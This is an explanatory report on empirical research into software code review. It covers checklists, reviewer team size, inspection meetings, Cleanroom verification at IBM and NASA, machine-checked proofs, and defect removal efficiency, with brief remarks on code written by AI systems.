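Basili describes another case in which people's attitude affected how well they read. After the experiment with Selby, his group at NASA made code reading part of its development process and was surprised that it had very little effect on the number of defects. The group suspected that developers read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. In a later experiment, developers who knew they could not test the code afterwards read it more effectively than those who knew they could.

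### Would a checklist fit code written by AI systems?

Checklists go out of date even when people write all the code. One of Fagan's checklist questions was whether any registers should be saved on entry to a routine. Registers are small storage locations inside the processor that most programmers today never handle directly. A checklist based on human errors could also be a poor match for AI-generated code if AI systems tend to make different errors.

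The effect of a poor match depends on how much attention the checklist takes away from other defects. Let q be the share of defects that belong to types on the list. If the list raises the detection rate for those types by g percentage points and lowers it for all others by l points, the overall rate changes by

q × g − (1 − q) × l

Suppose a reviewer without a checklist finds 50 percent of defects of every type. With the checklist, the reviewer finds 65 percent of the listed types and 40 percent of the others, so the gain g is 15 points and the loss l is 10. If 60 percent of the defects are of listed types, the overall rate rises to 55 percent. If only 20 percent are, it falls to 45 percent. The checklist raises the overall rate only when more than 40 percent of the defects are of listed types.

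These numbers are invented. In Porter, Votta and Basili's experiment, readers with scenarios found defects outside those scenarios as well as other readers did, so l appeared to be about zero. If the same is true of checklists, a badly matched list mostly wastes time. But those readers had two hours to follow a procedure on a short document. A reviewer who works through 22 questions and then approves the change may well have less patience for anything the questions don't cover.

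Fagan's own method would address the mismatch. A team could inspect a sample of an AI system's output, sort the defects by type, and write checklist questions about the frequent and costly ones. The team would have to repeat this if a new version of the system made different errors.

Software might also write a new checklist for each change. Braz and colleagues wrote their list of seven questions by hand to see how well such a checklist could work at best. They knew which vulnerabilities the code contained, an advantage that no tool would have with unfamiliar code. Reviewers who used the list still missed 43 percent of the vulnerabilities.

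## How much do extra reviewers and meetings add?

A second reviewer adds a good deal. Third and fourth reviewers add less, and how much less depends on whether they miss the same defects as the others. In meetings, reviewers find few defects that they wouldn't have found by reading longer alone, but meetings help them remove false alarms.

### What independent reviewers would find

Suppose every reviewer has the same chance p of finding any particular defect, and one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. Each reviewer misses a defect with probability 1 − p, so n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of defects that at least one of them finds is therefore

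1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reader independently finds half of the defects, two readers find 75 percent and four find 94 percent. By the same calculation, two people who each find 53 percent should find 78 percent together, which is close to the 76 percent that Hatton's pairs found.

However, the formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 90 percent of readers find each defect in one half of the list, and only 10 percent find each defect in the other half. The average reader still finds half of the defects. Four readers together will find nearly all of the easy ones but only 34 percent (1 − 0.9^4) of the hard ones, or 67 percent overall.

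| Number of readers | All defects equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 8 | over 99% | 78% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 94% |

Finding 94 percent of the defects takes about 20 readers, not the four that the simple formula predicts. If nobody could spot the hard defects, even a thousand readers would find only half of the total. Adding readers who miss the same defects as the others does little to help. The same problem could arise if an AI reviewer overlooks the kinds of error that a similar system makes when writing code.

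### The Lucent experiment

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested team size on a real project at Lucent. The study covered 88 inspections over 18 months while six developers built a compiler for the company's telephone-switching software. The compiler had about 65,000 lines of C++, including 10,000 from a prototype that were not inspected.

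For each piece of code, usually about 300 lines, the researchers chose at random how to inspect it. Either one team or two separate teams inspected the code, and each team had one, two or four reviewers in addition to the author. When there were two teams, the author either repaired the defects the first team found before the second team began, or made no repairs until both had finished. Repairing first should stop the second team from wasting time on defects already found. The researchers also drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

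| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, repairs in between | Two teams, no repairs in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 inspections | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | not tried | not tried |

A single reviewer found fewer defects per thousand lines than a team of two, but a team of four found no more than a team of two. Two teams of two found no more than one team of four or one team of two. Fixing the first team's defects before the second team inspected the code made no clear difference, though only nine inspections did this.

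The median effort was 22 person-hours per thousand lines, and it rose with the number of reviewers. Team size had no effect on delay. The median time from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was about ten working days for most arrangements, but 20 days for two teams of two with repairs in between. The researchers stopped using both that arrangement and single reviewers early because ineffective or very slow inspections were not acceptable on the project.

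Porter and colleagues did not know how many defects the code contained, so they couldn't calculate detection rates. They tried to estimate the total with capture-recapture, which relies on overlap between reviewers' findings, but reviewers often found completely different defects. They instead compared defects found per thousand lines. Random assignment makes that comparison fairer than the one in the Cisco study, but some pieces of code would still have had many more defects than others.

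The experiment found that four reviewers did no better than two, but it may have been less able to detect a difference than the researchers expected. A simulation they ran beforehand suggested that five inspections of each type could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. The simulation assumed that the code had 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, but the real inspections found a median of 12 per thousand. Unless reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the defects, the code had far fewer than the simulation assumed, and chance would have affected the results more.

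Twelve defects per thousand lines comes to three or four in a typical inspection. In the example with easy and hard defects, four readers find about 14 percent more defects than two readers do, which here would be half a defect more per inspection. An experiment with 13 teams of four could easily miss a difference that small.

The result is also puzzling because four reviewers should have brought roughly twice as many defects to the meeting as two. Individual reviewers found as many defects per line in the larger teams as in the smaller ones, and they rarely found the same defects. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams may have dismissed some real defects in the meeting, since they rejected a larger share of the issues that reviewers raised.

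The finding about single reviewers is more convincing. They probably did most of their inspections in the first few months, when reviewers in general were finding more defects per thousand lines, so the timing should have helped them.

*A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides, reports that the number of teams, their size and the repairs made between their reviews explained about 2 percent of the variation in defects found, while the code and the particular reviewers explained about 50 percent. Some of that 50 percent arises because longer pieces of code contain more defects, but it concludes that reviewers' expertise matters more than how an organisation arranges them.

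### Do meetings find new defects?

Fagan believed that inspectors find most errors in the meeting. Later researchers measured this by the meeting gain, which is the share of all defects found in the inspection that nobody had noted during preparation.

Watts Humphrey, who wrote about managing software development, put the share of defects first found in the meeting at about 25 percent. Lawrence Votta measured only about 5 percent in design inspections at AT&T, from which Lucent later split. In the Lucent experiment, the share was 30 percent. If an inspection finds 20 defects, the meeting adds 5 of them by Humphrey's figure, 1 by Votta's and 6 by Lucent's.

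McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked into the difference in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* and noticed that high meeting gains at Lucent went with particular developers. Some people looked for defects during preparation and reported them at the meeting, while others used preparation to learn the code and looked for defects at the meeting. A high meeting gain may therefore mean only that people left the search for defects until the meeting.

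Group discussion also seems to have played a modest part. The researchers had notes on this question for 40 percent of the inspections, and in those, only 30 percent of the meeting gains came during or just after a visible discussion. The reviewers may have found many of the others just by looking at the code a second time.

To test this, McCarthy and colleagues gave teams of three the water-level and cruise-control documents from the experiments on scenarios. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours, which it used in one of three ways:

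- The members studied the document without recording defects, then met to find them.
- The members looked for defects alone, then met to combine their findings and look for more.
- The members looked for defects alone, then did so again, and never met.

The experiment used 21 graduate students, and a later run used 27 professionals. According to *A Family of Empirical Studies*, the teams that never met found the most defects. They did no better than the others in the first session, so their advantage came from spending the second session reading rather than talking. Teams that met found five of the 42 defects in the water-level document more often than teams that didn't, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five. The teams that never met also raised the most false alarms.

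Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, compared 24 groups of three students, some looking for defects together and others separately. The study found no evidence that meeting helped groups find more defects, and meetings took more effort per defect found. Here too, people who met raised fewer false alarms.

The result also holds for code. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles*, a thesis by Lesley Land, reports two experiments with COBOL programs. Groups that met found more defects than the average individual, but no more than the combined lists of the same number of people working alone. The second comparison is the fair one because both sides have the same number of readers. Myers's success with pooled pairs also suggests that combining separate lists can work as well as meeting.

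The slides also cite a case study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, which found that inspections without meetings were as effective as those with them. This suggests that the results aren't limited to students and short documents, but the study wasn't a controlled experiment, so the teams that skipped meetings may have differed in other ways.

### Lost defects and false alarms

A meeting can also lose defects that someone found during preparation. In Porter's earlier experiments with students, these losses cancelled out the gains. *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) mentions two likely causes: colleagues may persuade a reviewer that a real defect is not one, or the reviewer may forget what the problem was. Forgetting is more likely when weeks pass between preparation and the meeting.

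Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, list other ways meetings go wrong. People keep quiet for fear of asking a stupid question, go along with the majority, let one person dominate, or leave the work to others. The last problem can also occur without a meeting, since a reviewer who sees three other names on a review may assume someone else will read it carefully.

At Lucent, about 26 percent of the issues that reviewers wrote down during preparation were dropped in meetings. Most of these were probably no loss, since only 13 percent of the issues from preparation were true defects, about half were false alarms, and the rest mostly concerned style. Among the issues recorded in the meetings, only 22 percent were false alarms. Nobody knows how many true defects were dropped along with the false alarms.

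Chris Sauer, Land and their colleagues expected this pattern from research on how groups perform. *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews* (Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues, 2000) argues that individual members' expertise is the main influence on how many defects a review finds. On this view, discussion rarely uncovers new defects, but it helps a group tell real defects from false alarms. Land's experiments support the point about false alarms.

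Whether filtering reports in a meeting is worth losing some real defects depends on how long each report takes to check. Suppose three reviewers report 10 real defects and 40 false alarms, then drop 2 of the real defects and 30 of the false alarms in their meeting. The author then has 18 reports to check instead of 50, but 2 real defects stay in the program. That would be a good trade for a minor internal tool but a bad one for software that controls a medical device.

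Votta proposed a compromise in which the author meets each reviewer separately to discuss that reviewer's findings. This avoids the need to find a time when everyone is free, and reviewers can't persuade each other to dismiss a defect. The author still can, however, and authors may be too ready to believe that their code is correct.

Scheduling inspections can cause substantial delay. Votta found that meetings made design inspections take about 30 percent longer from start to finish. Porter, Siy and Votta estimated that the roughly 1,500 inspections needed for one release of the telephone-switching software had stretched its schedule from 60 weeks to 70.

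Meetings have other benefits. Johnson and Tjahjono thought that meetings helped people learn to inspect, and suggested that an organisation could hold them at first and drop them once its reviewers had experience. They also found that meetings made participants more confident in the result, but this is a doubtful benefit given how much the professionals in Basili and Selby's study overestimated what they had found.

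### How many reviewers, and which ones?

Published advice on team size ranges from 2 people to 12. A study at IBM found no difference between teams of three, four and five. Weller's study found teams of four twice as effective as teams of three, but a team of three that read slowly did about as well as a team of four that read fast.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking which size finds the most defects. Boodoo and colleagues point out that this question has no useful answer, because anyone with some chance of finding a defect raises the expected total. They asked instead which size saves the most money:

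share of later costs saved = share of defects found × (1 − cost per defect now / cost per defect later)

Suppose a small team finds 60 percent of the defects and spends 2 hours per defect found, while a larger team finds 75 percent and spends 4 hours per defect found. If a missed defect takes 10 hours to find and repair later, the small team saves 60% × 0.8 = 48 percent of the later repair time, after subtracting review time, and the larger team saves 45 percent. If a missed defect takes 40 hours, the small team saves 57 percent and the larger team about 68 percent.

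Boodoo and colleagues studied 16 professionals who had separately inspected an 18-page software design with 19 planted defects. They combined the results to simulate teams of 2 to 15 people. The best team size depended on the cost of finding defects later and could be as large as 15, the largest they considered. They concluded that teams of two were far too small.

Their imaginary teams had some advantages over real ones, however, because nobody relied on a colleague to do the reading and no defect got lost when the lists were combined. The participants were also first-time inspectors, and extra readers add more when each one finds a small share of the defects. By the independence formula, going from two readers to four raises the detection rate from 19 to 34 percent if each finds 10 percent of the defects, but only from 99 to 99.99 percent if each finds 90 percent.

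For ordinary code, the best-supported choice is two reviewers who read separately before they compare notes. Hatton's inspections and the Lucent experiment both provide evidence that a second reviewer helps. The column in Communications of the ACM gives a similar figure, two or three. A third or fourth reviewer is easier to justify when a missed defect would have serious consequences, or when that person knows something the others don't.

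Differences between reviewers can matter more than their number. In the earlier example of a program with easy and hard defects, a typical reader could be paired with someone who has the opposite strengths and finds 90 percent of the hard defects but only 10 percent of the easy ones. Each would find half of the defects alone, but together they would find 91 percent, compared with 67 percent for four typical readers. Real reviewers are rarely such perfect opposites, but a database specialist and someone who knows the customers' needs may come closer than two people from the same team.

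An organisation can also create differences between reviewers by giving them different instructions. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the share who noticed the logged password from 3 to 46 percent. By the independence formula, a group of about 20 reviewers without the instruction would be as likely to notice the password as one reviewer with it.

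## Can programmers reason a program correct without running it?

Programmers can get a program nearly correct without running it. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* describes projects in which programmers never ran their code before handing it to testers. The testers found an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines, while ordinary code typically has 30 to 50 when programmers start testing it. But these programmers also wrote more careful specifications and simpler programs, so reasoning about the code probably explains only part of the difference.

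### How Cleanroom works

Harlan Mills, who also proposed the seeding formula in the second section, developed the Cleanroom method at IBM in the early 1980s. He named it after the dust-free rooms where manufacturers make computer chips, because its main aim is to keep defects out of a program rather than remove them later. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, describe the process, which has four main parts:

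1. Before any programming, a team writes a precise specification of what the program should do and how often users are likely to do each thing with it.
2. The team divides the program into increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines, that add up to the finished system.
3. The programmers write an increment and check by reasoning that it meets its specification. They don't run it.
4. A separate team tests the increment on random inputs that resemble expected use, and sends any failures back to the programmers.

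### Checking a program by reasoning

The programmer labels each block of code with its intended function, a short statement of what the block should do to the data. The team then checks whether the block does that. Linger lists the questions for the three basic ways of combining pieces of code. In this table, f is the intended function of the whole block, and g and h are its parts.

| Block | Questions |
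|---|---|
| Sequence: g, then h | Does g followed by h do f? |
| If-statement: g if the test is true, otherwise h | When the test is true, does g do f? When it is false, does h do f? |
| Loop: repeat g while the test is true | Does the loop always end? When the test is true, does g followed by f do f? When it is false, does doing nothing do f? |

In one of Linger's examples, a program should set w to the smaller of z and the absolute value of x (x without any minus sign). The programmer splits this into a sequence of two steps, first setting y to the absolute value of x and then setting w to the smaller of z and y. Together, the steps produce the intended result. An if-statement carries out the first step by setting y to −x when x is negative and to x otherwise. Both branches give the correct value for y.

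The price function from the first section contains a loop. Here it is again, with intended functions in square brackets:

```
# [return the sum of all the prices]
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    i = 0
    # [add the prices from position i to the end of the
    #  list to result, and set i to the length of the list]
    while i < len(prices) - 1:
        result = result + prices[i]
        i = i + 1
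    return result
```

The team asks the three questions about the loop:

- **Does it always end?** Yes. Each pass adds 1 to i, and the length of the list stays the same.
- **When the test is true, does one pass followed by f do f?** Yes. The pass adds the price at position i and moves on, and f then adds all the later prices.
- **When the test is false, does doing nothing do f?** No. With three prices, the test is false when i is 2. The price at position 2 still has to go into the total, and doing nothing leaves it out.

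The loop therefore fails the check for when it stops. If the programmer removes the "- 1", the test becomes false only when i equals the length of the list. No prices are left to add at that point, so doing nothing is correct.

In the first section, a test with the prices 3, 4 and 0 executed every statement but missed this defect. Reasoning avoids that weakness because the answer must hold for any last price, not just 0.

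The three questions are enough for any number of passes. The question about doing nothing covers a loop that stops immediately. A one-pass loop does its pass and then stops immediately, which the team has already checked. A two-pass loop does one pass and then behaves like a one-pass loop, and so on.

A team can therefore check a program in a limited number of steps even if the program has countless possible paths. In Linger's example, a procedure rearranges a queue so that odd numbers come before even ones. Its three loops require three questions each, its one if-statement requires two, and its four sequences require one each, for a total of 15. He says most questions take a few seconds in a team review, where people usually argue each point aloud rather than write a proof.

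The whole team has to agree on every answer, so an error survives only if everyone gets the same question wrong. This happens more often than it would if people's mistakes were independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. A reviewer can also say "yes" without thinking it through, as with a checklist.

### Reading from the code to its function

Code reading by stepwise abstraction, the method Basili and Selby taught their participants, uses the same idea in reverse, starting with the code and working out its function. Suppose a reader comes to this loop, where x is a whole number and not negative:

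```
while x > 1:
    x = x - 2
```

If x starts at 7, the loop reduces it to 5, 3 and then 1. If x starts at 6, it becomes 4, 2 and then 0. The reader can replace the loop with "set x to 1 if it is odd and to 0 if it is even" and move on to the surrounding code. The fourth section gives the detection rates of people who read this way.

An author's misleading label can't influence a reader who ignores the labels, but working out every function from scratch takes more effort.

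### Testing according to expected use

Cleanroom testers try to find out how often a program will fail for its users. In Linger's example, 32 percent of users' requests are updates, 14 percent are deletions, 46 percent are queries and 8 percent are print requests. The testers assign the numbers 0 to 31 to updates, 32 to 45 to deletions, 46 to 91 to queries and 92 to 99 to print requests. If they draw the random numbers 29, 11, 47, 52, 26 and 94, the test consists of two updates, two queries, another update and a print request.

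The testers record how long the program runs before each failure and use a formula to estimate its reliability:

mean time to failure = M × R^c

M is the average time between failures at the start, c is the number of corrections so far, and R is the factor by which each correction typically lengthens that time. If the program starts out failing every 10 hours and R is 1.2, it should fail about every 62 hours after ten corrections.

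This approach makes sense because some defects cause failures far more often than others. Mills and colleagues cite data on IBM's released products in which more than half of the errors each caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years of use. Removing over 60 percent of the errors could reduce the number of failures by less than 3 percent. A reviewer who finds 60 percent of the defects might therefore make a program much more reliable or hardly change it, depending on which defects they are.

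Testing by expected use tends to first find the defects that cause the most failures, but it can easily miss a rare defect with disastrous consequences. Linger suggests separate tests for functions that people rarely use but that must work, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

### The student experiment

*Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) compared 15 student teams that each wrote an email system of roughly 800 to 2,300 lines. The ten teams using Cleanroom could check their code's syntax but not run it, while the other five could run and test theirs. Every team planned a series of releases, and Selby tested each one and reported the failures.

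| Average result | Cleanroom teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% |
| Final tests passed, leaving out repeats of the same failure | 92.5% | 80.8% |
| Final tests passed, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% |
| Teams that made all their planned releases | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

The Cleanroom programs also had more comments and less complicated branching for their size. Most of the Cleanroom students missed being able to run their programs, but 81 percent said they would use the method again.

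The differences in quality could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large in Cleanroom's favor would still occur about 9 percent of the time for functions delivered and about 6 percent for tests passed without repeats. One of the other "teams" was a single experienced programmer, and without that person the figures rise to about 20 and 13 percent. The Cleanroom teams also came from a different year's class, so the researchers had not randomly assigned individual students to the methods.

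Both groups worked in increments and had Selby's independent testing, so neither practice explains the difference. However, the final Cleanroom programs didn't come from reasoning alone. Selby and colleagues believed that testing the earlier releases had revealed most of the faults the Cleanroom students had overlooked. These students prepared their code mainly with code reading, walkthroughs and inspections, so the experiment was a more direct test of the ban on running code than of the questions about loops and if-statements.

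### Cleanroom at NASA

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory first used Cleanroom in 1988, on a 34,000-line system for working out which way a satellite is pointing. *The Cleanroom Case Study in the Software Engineering Laboratory* (Green, Kouchakdjian and colleagues, 1990) describes the project. Two colleagues read each piece of code separately, and the author corrected the faults they found. They repeated this until the readers found no more, which usually took two or three rounds. The programmers spent about half their coding time reading.

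Design reviews found about 542 faults, code reading found 883, the compiler found 74 and the testers found 175. Readers and testers together found 1,058 faults by the end of system testing, and the readers found 83 percent of them.

This is a high rate, but it includes several rounds of reading and leaves out any faults the testers missed. Only 28.5 percent of the faults the readers found were on both readers' lists. If the readers were equally good and independent, each found about 44 percent of the faults present, and together they found about 69 percent. The code may therefore have had more faults than anyone found, unless the two readers tended to notice different things.

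The counts for each type of fault show where reading was weakest.

| Type of fault | Found by readers | Found by testers | Readers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data declaration | about 168 | about 9 | 95% |
| Use of data | about 283 | about 40 | 88% |
| Computation | about 79 | about 19 | 80% |
| Control flow | about 71 | about 21 | 77% |
| Interface | about 150 | about 60 | 72% |
| Starting values | about 44 | about 21 | 68% |

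Interface faults were the most common type left for the testers. In Basili and Selby's experiment, readers found more of these faults than testers did, but the programs were only a few hundred lines long. In a larger system, the two sides of an interface may be far apart in the code.

Published accounts disagree about how much this project gained from Cleanroom. Green and colleagues reported 3.3 errors per thousand lines during testing, compared with the laboratory's usual 6, and about 70 percent more code per hour. Linger reported 4.5 errors per thousand lines and an 80 percent gain in productivity. Basili later reported a 25 percent lower failure rate and a productivity gain of about 30 percent. Green and colleagues wrote before the final stage of testing was complete, which may explain why they reported the fewest errors. Their comparison slightly understates Cleanroom's advantage, because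 the laboratory's usual figure leaves out errors that programmers find when they test their own code.

The project was also a poor test of stepwise abstraction. Basili gave the programmers a presentation on it, but they had too little time to become skilled at it, so they read the code line by line in the order it was written. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as more thorough design or more time spent reading.

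According to Basili, a later in-house project also reduced errors, but a much larger contractor project, with about 160,000 lines, did less well. He suggests this was partly because of its size and the contractor's limited access to support. Another large contractor project then had very good results, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent the method from working.

### IBM's error counts

Linger reports on projects at IBM, NASA and elsewhere totaling more than half a million lines of code. Testers found from 0 to 5.1 errors per thousand lines, depending on the project. The projects had no control groups. Linger also had an interest in Cleanroom's success, because he worked at the IBM center that taught it.

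The results also depend on which lines Linger counts. One product, the COBOL Structuring Facility, turns tangled COBOL programs into equivalent ones that are easier to follow. Its testers found 179 errors, which he divides by the 52,000 lines of new code to get 3.4 per thousand lines. Dividing by all 85,000 lines in the product would give 2.1. Counting only new lines is fairer, but not everyone who quotes an error density does so.

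When tests find no errors in a small piece of code, the result may be due to chance. A team at IBM wrote 600 lines in which 130 tests found no errors. At the average rate of 3.3 errors per thousand lines, testing would find about two errors in 600 lines, and about 14 percent of the time it would find none.

These figures aren't detection rates, because they leave out the errors the programmers found before testing. If the code started with 30 to 50 errors per thousand lines and testers found 3.3, the programmers had removed 89 to 93 percent. If careful design had already halved the starting number, they had removed 78 to 87 percent. Both ranges assume that testing found every remaining error, which is especially doubtful here because testing by expected use can miss many defects that rarely show up.

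### How much is due to the reasoning?

Mills and colleagues give figures that roughly separate the effect of preventing errors from the effect of detecting them. They put the industry average at 50 to 60 errors per thousand lines, of which programmers customarily found 60 percent before running the code, leaving 20 to 24. Cleanroom teams made as few as half that many errors and found more than 90 percent of them before the first run, leaving about 3 or fewer. In this comparison, prevention reduced the remaining errors by a factor of two, and better detection reduced them by a further factor of about four.

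Something other than the reasoning method could have improved detection. In the experiment that Basili describes, developers read more effectively when they knew they couldn't test, which suggests that the ban on testing itself makes people more careful. Precise specifications also make departures from them easier to recognise.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an early project in which programmers verified about half of the software and debugged the rest in the usual way. The verified half accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than a tenth of the severe failures. Corrections to it took about a fifth as long as corrections to the rest. Both halves belonged to the same project, so differences between organisations can't explain this result. But the verified half may have been easier to write, or its programmers may have been more skilled.

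Programmers don't seem to need unusual experience to reason a program correct without running it. According to Green and colleagues, the programmers who developed the COBOL Structuring Facility had come straight from college.

Verification may also help by leading programmers to write simpler programs. Mills and colleagues advise programmers to rewrite any program that looks hard to verify, and the COBOL Structuring Facility team redesigned many of its programs for this reason. A reviewer who can't send a finished program back for simplification would lose that benefit.

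### Should programmers be forbidden to test their own code?

The ban on programmers testing their own code is hard to defend if the only goal is to find as many defects as possible. Reading and testing find somewhat different defects, so skipping either one should leave more defects in the code. A compiler can also find a missing comma in seconds. At NASA, 62 percent of the FORTRAN routines compiled on the first attempt, and typing errors caused most of the failures. NASA later let programmers compile their code before anyone read it.

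Reasoning also depends on knowing what other people's code does. A team at IBM wrote part of a program for laying out graphics, and their code called hundreds of functions from outside the project. Testers found 5.1 errors per thousand lines. Linger attributes all but 1.9 of these to connecting with outside code and to misunderstandings of the programming language and the graphics system. A programmer who reasons correctly from a wrong belief about an outside function still produces a defect, and trying out the function might have corrected the belief. NASA's programmers sometimes spent longer searching the documentation than a quick experiment would have taken.

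Supporters of the ban reply that letting programmers test their own code has hidden drawbacks. Linger argues that programmers who debug their code often introduce deeper errors while repairing shallow ones, and that a unit test checks only a few of the possible paths. People other than the programmer test Cleanroom programs, and the errors left over from verification tend to be simple. Basili reports that on the first NASA project, 95 percent of the faults took less than an hour to fix, compared with the usual 58 percent.

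The ban also means that every failure goes on record, because programmers can't quietly fix errors by running the code themselves. That may be a large part of why the ban makes them careful. An organisation could try to keep this incentive without the ban by letting programmers run their code only after the review and recording any failures they find. None of the Cleanroom studies tested this.

### Proofs checked by machine

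When people check an argument about a program, all of them can accept the same bad step. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. Around 1990, researchers used one on a well-known method for synchronising computers' clocks and found major flaws in a published journal proof.

A proof checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. If a language model writes a program together with a proof that the checker accepts, a person doesn't have to follow the proof, or even read the code, to know that the program meets its formal specification. Someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want.

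Such a specification can look reasonable and still allow a useless program. Suppose the specification for a sorting program is "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets it, whatever the input. The specification also has to require that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. A proof checker can't report that this requirement is missing, because the proof is valid without it.

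Specifications often need correction in practice. For a typical ground-support system at NASA, programmers sent about 300 formal questions about the specifications, which went through 150 to 200 formal updates. Green and colleagues say people considered these specifications good. Many of the updates reflected changes to the spacecraft rather than mistakes, so the numbers aren't an error rate. At IBM, the specification for the 600 lines that passed all 130 tests also had to change when people used the software in another environment.

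Reading a specification isn't necessarily quicker than reading a program. Two sentences are enough to specify sorting, while the code may be long and intricate, so a machine-checked proof would save a reviewer a lot of work. For the COBOL Structuring Facility, however, the specification was about four times as long as the design. A reviewer approving such a specification could miss defects for the same reasons readers miss them in code.

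## How many defects survive reviews, static analysis and testing together?

The consultant Capers Jones estimated in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2011) that about 15 percent of the defects in an average American software project survive until release. A particular project's share depends heavily on whether reviewers, tools and testers miss the same defects. It also depends on what people count as a defect, especially when they judge static analysis.

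### Combining the stages

Defect removal efficiency is the share of defects that developers removed before release, out of all the defects known by a stated date after release. It usually covers all of a project's work to find and repair defects, rather than a single review or test.

Suppose a program has 100 defects. A review removes 60 percent of them, which leaves 40. Static analysis removes 25 percent of those, which leaves 30, and testing removes half of the rest. Fifteen defects survive, so the efficiency is 85 percent. The calculation multiplies the shares that the stages leave behind:

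share surviving = (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.15

Like the independence formula for several reviewers, this assumes that the defects one stage misses are no harder than any others for the next stage to find. The table below instead assumes that 60 of the defects are easy to find and 40 are hard. Used alone, the three stages would still find 60, 25 and 50 percent of all the defects.

| | 60 easy defects | 40 hard defects | All 100 |
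|---|---|---|---|
| Found by review alone | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Found by static analysis alone | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Found by testing alone | 75% | 12.5% | 50% |
| **Defects that survive all three** | **1** | **27** | **28** |

Now 28 defects survive instead of 15, and nearly all of them are hard. In the worst case, the tools and testers find nothing that the reviewers missed, and 40 survive. In the best case, none survive, because the tools find 25 of those 40 and the testers find the other 15. The rates for the separate stages therefore can't show how many defects a project will release.

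### Jones's averages

Jones worked at IBM in the 1970s, when the company began recording the defects it found in requirements, designs, code, manuals and repairs. His 2011 paper gives a range for each way of finding defects. These are some of them:

| Stage | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Static analysis | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Informal review by colleagues | 35% | 50% | 60% |
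| Automated unit testing | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| System testing | 27% | 42% | 55% |

Jones reports that whole projects remove an average of 85 percent of their defects, with the best removing about 99 percent and the worst less than 80. He says that projects exceed 95 percent only if they combine inspections, static analysis and testing.

The 85 percent covers requirements defects as well as coding defects. By his averages, projects remove 95 percent of coding defects but only 77 percent of requirements defects. Requirements defects make up 20 percent of all defects and about 31 percent of those that reach customers. Coding defects make up 35 percent of the total but only about 12 percent of those that reach customers.

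The averages are approximate, and Jones says they come from more than 13,000 projects. Companies hired him to assess their software, so the projects are unlikely to be a random sample. The paper doesn't list the projects or say how many recorded the results of each stage. Jones writes that companies that don't measure their efficiency are usually "well below 85%" when he assesses them. A company without defect records can't supply the counts needed to calculate its efficiency, so at least some of these figures are presumably estimates.

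Measured efficiency also depends on how long defects are counted after release. Jones counts the defects that customers report in the first 90 days, while the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects project data, stops after 30. The shorter period makes the same product's efficiency look higher because it misses defects reported later. A product that hardly anyone uses in its first three months will also appear to have had few defects.

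The date matters when quoting Jones, because his 1996 and 2011 figures give very different impressions of what an inspection achieves. According to IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects*, he wrote in 1996 that design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70 percent of a product's defects. By 2011 he was giving an average of 85 percent for code inspections alone. The figures don't contradict each other, because the earlier one is a minimum.

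Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* that nobody knows the total number of defects, which is a common objection to defect removal efficiency. Jones himself calls the measurement "tricky" in practice, because companies also have to deal with invalid reports and defects inherited from earlier versions. A company can still learn whether it is improving if it always uses the same rules and cut-off date and the share of unreported defects stays about the same, but comparisons between companies are much less reliable.

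### What the open studies found

Wagner (2006) reviewed 68 papers in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*. Tests found an average of 50 percent of the defects, with published rates ranging from 7 to 89 percent. Inspections found an average of 34 percent, with rates ranging from 8.5 to 93 percent.

Wagner's average for inspections is far below Jones's 85 percent, but the two aren't comparable. Wagner used "inspection" for any reading of a document to find defects, so his list includes people reading alone. He also gave every published figure equal weight, and one experiment contributed 16 figures for readers with different methods and reading times. The lowest was 8.5 percent, after at most two hours of reading. Without that experiment, the listed figures average roughly 44 percent.

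Jones's 50 percent for informal reviews is close to what single readers achieved in controlled experiments. His 85 percent for formal code inspections is higher than the 76 percent that Hatton's pairs found and the 64 percent for code inspections in IBM's pilot project. Perhaps his clients inspected unusually well, or their defect totals left out more of the defects that everyone had missed.

### Static analysis compared with reviews and tests

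The sources differ most on static analysis, for which Jones also gives an average of 85 percent. Wagner and colleagues ran three tools, dating from about 2005, on five Java projects, four of them from a telephone company. They also tested all five projects and reviewed one. Experienced developers checked which of the tools' warnings pointed to real defects.

| Effect of the defect | Defects found | By tools | By review | By tests |
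|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes the program | 37 | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Gives a wrong result | 26 | 15% | 50% | 35% |
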